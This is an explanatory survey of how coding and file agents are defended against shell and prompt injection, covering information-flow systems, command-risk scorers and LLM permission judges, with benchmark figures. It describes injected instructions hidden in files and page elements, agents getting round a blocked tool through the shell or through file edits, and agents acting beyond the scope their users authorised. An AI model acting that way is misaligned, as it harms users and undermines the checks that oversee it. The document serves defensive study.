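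RyotaK's list from April 2024 shows patches for Haskell, Node.js, PHP and Rust, and documentation changes, made or planned, for Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby. It also records that Java's maintainers declined to fix the problem.

Rust's first patch left a gap. The library applied the `cmd.exe` rules only if the program's name ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`. But Windows ignores spaces and dots at the end of a file name, so when a name ended in `.bat. .`, Windows ran the file as a batch file while Rust used the ordinary escaping. *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (Albini, 2024) rates the severity as low because few programs would meet the conditions. Rust 1.81.0 closed the gap in September 2024.

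### Whether validation should come first

Guides to secure programming disagree about how much to rely on rules like these. The first requirement in the UK Department for Education's *Processing user input* is to accept expected input and reject anything else. Red Hat lists validating and sanitising input as the first of four practices and using safe functions as part of the second, but its sample of secure code relies on an argument list. According to a G5 Cybersecurity guide, allowlists and strong data types eliminate more than 90% of injection attacks if developers implement them properly.

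GitHub (2022) calls restricting the input a powerful technique but advises against using it as the main defence against injection. The *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* lists separating arguments from the command as the first layer of defence and validation as the second. MITRE also ranks escaping above validation.

The argument for validating first is that checking a value on entry protects every later use of it, including unplanned ones. Validation can also reject a value such as `-d`, which a program may read as an option even when it is quoted. The argument against is that nobody knows on entry where the value will end up, and a character that is harmless in one program can be an instruction in another. Free text also has no fixed form to check, and any field that someone forgets to validate is left unprotected. G5 Cybersecurity's guide acknowledges some of these limits and describes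 safer interfaces and careful encoding as critical where robust validation is difficult.

For file names, the second group has the better case. The 90% figure may be plausible for web forms full of dates and postcodes, but file names are close to free text, and a rule strict enough to make them safe in an unquoted command rejects too many. *CWE-77* tells developers to validate against an allowlist and never to sanitise or escape, even when they already use an argument list. Its own rule for file names would then reject `Anna's notes.pdf` even when the name could do no damage. For hashes, ports and session IDs, the order hardly matters, since a harness can apply both defences with almost no downside.

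### What an agent does after a refusal

When a web form rejects a value, the visitor can type another. An agent is usually partway through a task when it gets the error, and the file still needs compressing. If the harness checks each file name just before using it, some files may already be compressed by the time it reaches a bad one, so it is better to check all the names before starting.

Asking the user is the simplest response. It works for one strange file, but a user who is asked about seven files in ten will soon approve everything or stop using the agent.

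The harness can also rename the file, as long as it does this with a library function and not through a shell. The new name must be unused, or the harness repeats the mistake of turning `budget;.xlsx` into `budget.xlsx`. A temporary name is safer because other documents may refer to the old one. For example, the harness could rename Anna's file to `file-0002.pdf`, compress it, and name the result `Anna's notes.pdf.gz`.

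Skipping the file is reasonable when the user can accept an incomplete result, as long as the agent lists what it left out. A backup that silently omits every file with an apostrophe in its name is worse than one that fails, because the user will find out only when they need the missing files.

Often, though, the model will try another way to finish the task. Suppose a dedicated compression tool rejects `-d` and the model also has a shell. It may write `gzip *`, which decompresses files in the folder as in case C. The rule applies only to the compression tool, so the model has bypassed it without any instruction from an attacker. Blocking the shell prevents this workaround but has the drawbacks described earlier.

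A better error message can make the workaround unnecessary by giving the model another way to proceed, such as requesting file number 3, which the harness then opens without putting the name in a command. The message should identify the file only by its number. Otherwise an attacker could write an instruction as a file name, and the harness would repeat it to the model in the error when it refused the name.

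## Keeping outside content away from the model that writes commands

In case D, the model that writes the commands follows an instruction inside a file. A harness can prevent this by rejecting the whole source, so that the model never reads it. Quoting, argument lists and rules for names do not help in this case.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to meet this standard, so they propose agents that can do less.

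### A file assistant in five designs

Their first case study is an assistant that finds and organises files on a user's computer. A user might ask it to collect all tax-related PDFs in one folder, sort the Downloads folder into categories, or rename songs by artist and title with the help of an online service. The attacker controls the contents and names of one or more files, and wants the assistant to run harmful commands or leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge five designs:

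| Design | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a full shell | Can in principle do every task, but may delete many files by accident | Any file the model reads could make it run arbitrary code |
| The same, but the user confirms each command | Cumbersome, and many users will not understand the commands | An attacker could probably make a harmful command look innocent |
| A fixed menu of actions | Most of the work falls to the developer, and the fuzzy search is mostly lost | Immune to prompt injection |
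| A plan fixed before reading | Difficult if one command depends on the result of another | Harmless-looking commands can still do damage in combination |
| A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer | Good for tasks that split up by file, impossible for some others | A malicious file affects only what happens to that file |

Allowing only a few commands does not make the first design safe. `find` can run a program on each file it matches, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

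With a fixed menu, the model translates the request into one of the developer's ready-made commands and never sees the output. If the menu has an entry for compressing a folder, the text in `agenda.txt` does no harm because no model reads it. The outcomes of cases A to C depend on how the developer wrote that entry. A request for tax-related PDFs fails unless the developer foresaw it.

A fixed plan allows more. The model lists the tool calls it needs before it reads anything, and the harness runs only those calls. A plan to list a folder, read each file and compress the final versions has no step that creates an empty file, so the text in `agenda.txt` cannot add one. But the text can still influence the arguments. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, the plan contains only `find` and `mv`, and an injection makes the model use them to find sensitive files and move them to a public network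 drive. A plan restricts almost nothing if one of its steps is "run a shell command", because the whole command is then an argument.

In the fifth design, a controlling model sends each file to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and can answer only in a set format. For the tax documents the answer is yes or no, and for the Downloads folder it is one of a fixed list of categories. If `agenda.txt` contains an instruction to run `touch EXTRA.pdf`, the copy cannot run the command or pass the instruction on. At worst it gives a wrong answer, and the assistant puts that one file in the wrong place.

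The songs are harder because artist names and titles are free text, which can contain instructions to the controlling model. The assistant therefore needs a way to use this text without letting that model read it.

### Passing a value by reference

The programmer Simon Willison described such a method in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". A privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software carries values between them, and the privileged model refers to each value only by a name.

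FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, does this with labels. Suppose a user asks it to rename `track01.mp3`:

1. The request enters the planning model's context, which so far carries the label "trusted".
2. The model calls the song service on `track01.mp3`.
3. The service returns a title, which the harness labels "untrusted". Adding the title to the context would make the context untrusted too, so the harness stores it under a new name, such as `#identify_song_0`, and shows the model only that name.
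4. The model asks for `track01.mp3` to be renamed to `#identify_song_0`.
5. The harness replaces the reference with the stored title, which keeps its label.
6. The harness compares the labels with its policy. The policy might require that a trusted context produced the decision to rename and the choice of file, but allow the new name to come from anywhere.
7. If the call passes, the harness runs the rename tool.

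The planning model never reads the title, so an instruction in the title cannot change what the model does next. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that need hiding. In a folder listing, for example, it could leave the file sizes visible and replace the names with references.

Some tasks need the same tool calls whatever the data contains. References are enough for compressing every file in a folder, for example, but compressing only the final versions requires reading the files. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether a file is final and show the planning model only a yes or no. The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries a single bit, but refuse untrusted free text, which could carry an instruction. The tests of FIDES described below did not use these restricted answers.

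### The value still reaches a command

A reference hides the title from the planning model, but the shell still receives it. If the rename tool pastes the title unquoted into an `mv` command, the shell will run the `touch` command in a song title like `x; touch EXTRA.pdf` and create the stray file, as in case A. The planning model cannot detect this because the title is never in its input.

The harness therefore has to quote the title, pass it in an argument list or rename the file with a library function. References make this easier because the harness inserts the title instead of the model copying it, so the harness knows exactly which characters to quote.

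The tool still has to replace the slash in the artist's name when a song is by AC/DC, because a file name cannot contain one. The new file name is also outside content. If the harness does not keep a record of that, the next folder listing will bring the song's title into the planning model's context after all.

### Systems that track where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and has the planning model write a complete program before any tool runs. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the program is in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. A program for compressing final versions might look like this, with invented function names:

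```python
for file in list_files("reports"):
    final = ask_reader("Is this a final version?", read_file(file), bool)
    if final:
        compress(file)
```

The instruction in `agenda.txt` reaches only `ask_reader`, the quarantined model. The awkward names from cases A to C reach only `compress`, whose developer has to handle them safely.

The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. This matters because an attacker may change a value the program uses without changing the program itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered file name or recipient's address as examples, and describes how the tags stop such a change from sending data to the wrong place.

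Tags on values do not cover every case. If the last line of the program were `delete("drafts")`, its argument would come from the planning model and count as trusted, even though an untrusted file had determined whether that line ran. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, confirms that tags that track data but not the program's branches are not enough for some plans.

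*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind, which it calls branch steering. The agent in the paper operates a computer by looking at the screen, and its program includes a branch for closing cookie notices. The agent clicked on an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice and ended up on the attacker's website, even though it had followed its program exactly. In the compression example, an attacker could write in `agenda.txt` that it is a final version.

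FIDES plans one call at a time, so it can react to what happens. Its planning model can open a reference and read the text, but the context then becomes untrusted and the harness refuses later calls that need a trusted one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the model often opened references it did not need, because it did not know the policy. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, tells the model which tools need a trusted context and requires it to justify opening a reference.

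Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a text before the model reads it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Shells make this tracking harder. *MetaPI* (2026) gives the example `cat log | sort > report`, which reads one file and writes another in a single command. A later command can use the result without any argument that records where the data came from. Kim and colleagues designed their shell, Flowsh, for this problem. It labels files and connections as a command runs, with one label for a file's contents and another for its name. All the names in a folder share a label, so one downloaded attachment can make the whole listing untrusted.

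Flowsh would still let an agent run `gzip *` in such a folder. In the configuration that Kim and colleagues tested, an untrusted command may change ordinary files in the working folder but not sensitive ones, such as scripts that run when a shell starts. Flowsh would therefore also allow an injected `touch EXTRA.pdf`, but it would intervene if the injected command tried to change a start-up script or send confidential data to a stranger.

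### Withdrawing the shell after reading

A much simpler rule is for the harness to set a single flag when outside content enters the context and refuse every shell command from then on. This needs no references and no second model. The harness must also refuse other tools with lasting effects, such as those that edit files.

Under this rule, an agent can compress a folder and then read `agenda.txt`, but it cannot read the file first to decide whether to compress it. Even listing the folder sets the flag, since a file name can contain an instruction. An agent could skip the listing and run `gzip *`, but gzip's error messages also contain file names, so the first error would end the agent's access to the shell.

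The flag must also persist after the conversation ends, as Flowsh's labels do. If the agent saves notes on what it has read and treats them as trusted in a new conversation, an instruction can pass from the outside content into the notes, and from there into the new conversation.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* compares the simple rule with references on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. The attacks are instructions hidden in e-mails, files and other data. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the percentages are for tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

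| | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| No risky calls after reading untrusted text | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| References that the model can never open | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases found on inspection to be harmless or wrongly scored. All three defences stopped every attack, but the simple rule halved the average completion rate across the four areas, from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%. Travel is an exception because the policy allowed many of its tools even after the agent had read untrusted text.

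FIDES needs its policy check as well as its references. With the check switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening a reference and following instructions inside it.

Part of the loss came from the model, because GPT-4o confused the names of references and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the simple rule grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts a similar improvement for CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing code. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 to 77% of tasks securely.

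Kolluri and colleagues object to the baseline in these comparisons, an undefended agent that takes every action without asking, because real products usually ask a person before a risky action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks this way. Label tracking without references raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and Prudentia to 59.1%. By this measure, keeping outside text from the planner lets an agent do more alone, but only compared with an agent that would otherwise have to ask.

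Keeping outside text away from the model interferes least with tasks that do not depend on what the text says. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or votes on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Attacks diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. Hiding the attacker's text probably helped Prudentia complete tasks, because the text often confused the undefended agent.

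Fixed programs perform worse when an agent cannot predict what it will find. Foerster and colleagues' programs for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallback code that did not run. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

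A harness could instead scan everything with a detector and stop the agent when it finds a suspected attack. Das and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo with an existing detector. No attacks succeeded, but the detector raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o's completion rate when there was no attack fell from 69.1% to 7.2%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from 88.7% to 8.2%.

The CommandSans tool deletes only the words it recognises as instructions to an AI system, then lets the agent carry on. Its stronger version cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 34.7% to 3.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. But it doesn't guarantee protection, and by design it leaves in place instructions addressed to people. An attacker could write the instructions in `agenda.txt` as a note to colleagues, and the agent might still follow them.

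None of these benchmarks has a real shell except OSWorld, and the models are one or more generations old. Kim and colleagues' tests of Flowsh from November 2026 are more relevant to shell commands. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on their own set of office-type tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a terminal. In the runs below nobody was available to approve anything:

| | Successful attacks | Office-type tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
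|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Every shell command refused | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as the malicious text enters its context, so the 51 out of 51 does not mean that GPT-6.2 Sol obeys every injection. Flowsh's zero therefore does not depend on how well the model resists, which makes it stronger evidence than the zeros on AgentDojo.

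These results are a better guide than the AgentDojo figures to what an agent with a shell can do under such a defence. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh completed about four fifths as many tasks as the undefended agent, and nearly three times as many as the agent without a shell. But the loss on office-type tasks is still large. Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures, it had blocked a network request or a tool call that needed approval, so a better model is unlikely to remove the loss.

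### Instructions that an agent has to follow

The best argument for total exclusion is that it works without anybody having to recognise an attack. Other defences train a model to ignore injected instructions or try to detect them, and attackers can keep rephrasing until something works. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues broke a combination of two training-based defences every time and twelve other defences with similar ease. One successful attack may be enough, since a shell command can usually do whatever the user can. Exclusion does little to limit an agent that compresses, sorts or renames files, because the planning model seldom needs to know what the files contain.

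Coding agents are different because most of their job is reading outside content and acting on it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents another defence for such agents, points out that CaMeL follows a plan fixed in advance, whereas a coding agent has to change its plan when, for example, a test fails. Foerster and colleagues likewise see a basic limit to both CaMeL and FIDES when untrusted data contains the steps to take. Three everyday tasks show how much quarantined readers and references can do.

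A quarantined reader can read test output and report which tests failed and on which lines, using only numbers and names from a list of known tests. That is often enough to find the faulty code. But the agent has to read that code to repair it, and in a stranger's repository the code and its comments are also outside content.

Suppose a build fails because a package is missing. The harness can pass the package's name to the install command by reference and quote it correctly, but the agent still installs whatever the attacker named, and a package can run code during installation. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a downloaded research paper tells the agent to install a comparison tool, which overwrites protected files and sends the user's confidential design document to the attacker. Passing the name by reference makes the problem worse in one respect, because the planning model cannot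 see a suspicious name.

**Following a README.** A project's README file often tells people which commands to run. If a quarantined reader extracts those commands and the harness runs them, the agent is still obeying outside content. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent, the reader turns documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive this formatting, but the agent loses all explanations and examples, and installation steps do not fit the format.

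In practice a developer has to declare some outside content trusted. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled the task's own files and the public package repositories as trusted. The agent could therefore read instructions and test output without restriction, so the 61.8% is weak evidence of how Flowsh would do with a stranger's repository. Prudentia would let the user endorse the README instead, but if the user misses an injection in it, the model reads the injected text as trusted and can act on it without further approval.

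## Checking the finished command by program

A coding agent that follows a stranger's README will sometimes write a command that serves the stranger instead of the user. By then the outside content is no longer a separate value that can be quoted or rejected, but the harness can still inspect the finished command and refuse to run it.

A program that checks the whole command does not need to know which characters came from outside. It applies the same check whether the model copied a name from outside content, followed an instruction in it or made a mistake of its own. But it must determine whether running the command would do harm using only the command and perhaps the user's request.

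### Text that the shell has yet to expand

The check happens before the shell starts, so the line still contains unexpanded variables, command substitutions and wildcards. A program checking `gzip $name` cannot determine which file gzip will receive. If the check interprets the text differently from the shell, the harness may approve one command and the shell may run another. The two interpretations differ most when the check is a plain text search, which ignores the shell's grammar.

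In June 2026 the company Adversa AI surveyed eleven open-source agents and found the command guards inadequate in ten of them, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Parsing the command catches some of what a text comparison misses. Suppose a user of Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has allowed every command that begins with `gzip`. A text comparison would accept the whole of `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` from case A. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the editor splits a chained command and compares each part with the user's rules, so `touch` would need its own permission.

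The agent whose guard held up in the survey was Continue, a coding assistant. The security vendor Waxell lists the five parts of its evaluator in *GuardFall Shell Injection*, in this order:

1. Split the command into tokens.
2. Detect anything the shell will expand.
3. Apply the same checks to any command nested inside another.
4. Check which program receives the output of a pipe.
5. Compare the command with an explicit list of disabled commands.

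The researchers estimate that an experienced engineer could build such an evaluator in about two days. Its effectiveness then depends largely on the list in step 5 and on what the harness does with the verdict. VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist* reports that in unattended runs Continue blocks only commands that the evaluator disables outright, and that the list omits some destructive ones. A "high risk" rating therefore does not stop a command in these runs. Omissions are the usual weakness of a denylist, and a sound parser does not fix them.

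### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds up several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one list. The program receives a single command and a little information about the file system, such as where the project folder is, but not the user's request or the conversation.

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form without running any of it. For example, it removes an outer call to a second shell, so `sh -c 'gzip agenda.txt'` becomes `gzip agenda.txt`. It keeps the original text as well, so later steps can examine both. It then parses the result into a tree, much as Su and Wassermann's checker does, and computes four scores between 0 and 1:

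| Evidence | Weight | What determines the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.3 | The kind of program, plus extra for risky options | Reading a file 0; copying one 0.15; fetching from the network 0.40; wiping a disk 1.00 |
| Path | 0.3 | The most sensitive file or folder the command touches | Project file 0; reading a system setting 0.10; changing one 0.70; cloud credentials 0.85 |
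| Pattern | 0.3 | The strongest match among 139 rules for known attacks | Confidence in the rule, multiplied by 1.00 if it comes from MITRE's attack catalogue or 0.60 if the authors wrote it |
| Structure | 0.1 | The riskiest shell feature in the command | Ordinary pipe 0.05; command substitution 0.30; text piped into a shell 1.00 |

The total is the weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

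Below 0.15, CARE allows the command. From 0.35 upwards, it denies it. In between, it issues a warning, which needs a further decision.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a harmless `rsync` command that copies a finished build to another computer. It scores 0.40 for meaning because it uses the network, and 0.75 for pattern because it matches a rule about transfers between machines. The other two scores are zero. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

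CARE then turns a warning into a denial if it finds a confident match with a rule from a public catalogue, a high meaning score in a dangerous category, a write to a protected path, or any access to secrets. If it finds none of these, it sends the command and the evidence it has to a language model, which must answer "safe" or "dangerous" and choose "dangerous" when unsure. The model allowed the `rsync` command.

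CARE scores both the meaning and the path of `rm -rf /`, MITRE's example of a harmful second command, at 1.00. That gives 0.6 before CARE checks any patterns, so the command never reaches the model.

CARE would probably allow all four test cases. `touch` creates an empty file in the project folder, which is no more dangerous than agents' routine actions, and CARE cannot detect that the user did not ask for it. It would classify case C as an ordinary use of gzip. CARE assesses how much damage a command could do, so it catches an injection only if the injected command is itself harmful.

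### What CARE caught and missed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from two public collections of attacks, and most of the safe ones from a collection of everyday bash commands. They had tuned the weights and thresholds on other commands, and they excluded from the test any command that shared a template with those.

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands, or 75.91%, and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones, or 0.91%. F1 combines the two kinds of error in one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked commands that were dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous commands that the program blocked), which works out as

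F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly blocked + missed) = 334 / (334 + 3 + 53) = 85.64%

The static version of CARE never consults a model and blocks every command that gets a warning. The table compares both versions with the strongest alternatives:

| | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | F1 | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |
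| CARE, static version | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| A language model asked about every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Best other rule-based guard | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |

The model makes little difference here because CARE rarely uses it. Of 117 commands with a warning, CARE denied 94 on strong evidence and sent 23 to the model, which blocked 20 and released 3, all harmless `rsync` commands.

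The lower threshold matters far more. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise the share of dangerous commands caught to 96.82%, but CARE would also block 23.10% of the safe ones. This is probably because a program missing from CARE's word list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, enough on its own to trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.10.

An F1 score also depends on the share of commands that are dangerous, which was two in five in this test. Real agents seldom write dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues consider a case where one command in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, even with a false positive rate below 1%.

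The mistakes did little harm on ordinary tasks. An agent with CARE completed 57.00% of 300 shell tasks, compared with 57.33% with no guard. When the agent had up to five turns per task, so that it could try again after a refusal, it completed 65.33% with or without CARE. With Granite Guardian, it completed 49.33%.

Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on three other collections of attacks, each paired with safe commands from a separate pool. Its F1 fell to 68.91% and 66.33% on two of them but rose to 88.62% on the third, which consists of disguised commands. CARE blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of the safe commands in these tests, far more than in the main test, partly because the pool deliberately includes harmless commands that look alarming.

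In the hardest test, Liu and colleagues asked a language model to write commands for 600 attacks, then ran the commands in an isolated container to measure harm directly. Without a guard, 74.83% of the commands ran successfully. With the static version of CARE, 37.33% got past the check and ran, and with full CARE, 52.50% did.

Consulting the model therefore let through about 91 more attack commands out of 600. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, both wrote and judged the attacks. The static version is better for an agent that reads strangers' files, since its few extra false blocks do little harm. Even then, half of the attack commands that worked without a guard still worked with one. CARE also checks one command at a time, so it can miss harm that several innocent-looking commands do together.

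### A language model as the judge

A rule-based check can't tell whether the user wanted a command. Claude Code's auto mode gives that question to a second language model, which sees the user's messages along with the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each action passes through up to three tiers:

- **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every shell command, because the judge would otherwise never see the riskiest commands.
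- **Edits inside the project.** These also run without a check, since a user can review them later in the version history.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project go to the judge.

The judge works in two stages. It first answers yes or no on whether to block the action, without reasoning, and is told to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

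Its instructions include some exceptions and more than twenty rules on what to block, such as sending internal data outside or switching off logging. By default, it treats only the repository the user is working in as trusted. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

The harness removes tool output and the agent's own commentary from what the judge reads. Injected instructions arrive through tool output, which includes file contents, web pages and command results. The commentary might contain a persuasive but wrong argument for the action. If the agent follows a file's instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address, the judge sees the command and the user's unrelated request, but not the file. Anthropic argues that this information is enough for the judge to block the command.

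Withholding tool output from the judge removes evidence it could use. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, the judge cannot tell whether the agent took that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In case A, the folder listing would show that the semicolon belongs to a file name, but the listing is also tool output, so the judge does not see it. The judge can detect only that nobody asked for `touch`.

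Anthropic's figures from March 2026 come from three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

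At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal, if errors are independent. Auto mode therefore returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, it asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

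### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, reported far worse results. Claude Code worked on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Of the actions that fell outside those targets, 81.0% went ahead.

Part of the problem was that the judge never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the judge, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

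Ambiguity in the requests explained most of the out-of-scope actions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

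Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They asked each product's judge about exactly the same actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
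| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the judges. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a more capable judge did not help. With the original requests, Codex's judge missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a more capable model from the same company missed 82.

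The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a user's own instructions may not be. The results for Claude Code also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its judge was inconsistent. In three runs with the original requests, the judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of those actions, whereas a fixed set of rules would have given the same results each time.

Some errors remained because a judge gave more weight to the size of the risk than to the user's limits. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's judge rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

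### What else the judge should see

Yang and colleagues also tested whether seeing tool output helps the judges, using the same procedure with nine models. With the original requests, it did not help overall. The judges missed 58% of out-of-scope actions without it and 62% with it. Once the requests stated the limits, adding tool output reduced the misses from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so the judge needs an earlier listing to tell who owns the job.

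This is only partial evidence against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output. None of the tool output in these comparisons contained text written to deceive the judge, so Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of including it but not the risk. Anthropic had tried giving its judge tool output together with the agent's commentary, and found that the judge recognised fewer overeager actions.

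Auto mode has since adopted a compromise in which the harness looks up selected facts itself and passes them to the judge. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these include whether the destination of a git push is public or private, and the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Such facts are much harder to forge than a paragraph in a web page, although a repository's state can include file names that a stranger chose.

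Anthropic made these changes during a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks the judge missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had no access to part of the attack set, so the improvement probably didn't come only from fitting the judge to known examples.

In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the judge works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is better evidence for checking, because its reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

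The zero result also did not hold for long outside the test. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher published an attack on 26 August 2026 that succeeded in at least three of five runs in each configuration. By then Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, citing, among other things, a comparison with 1,053 human testers.

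A harness can also test a command before the judge decides on it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and receives a short report of its effects. In one task, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program called `tool`. The command `./tool` is exactly what the user requested, and auto mode allowed it, but the program also overwrites the project's source code. The report shows the overwritten file, so the approver blocks the command and the agent copies the files itself.

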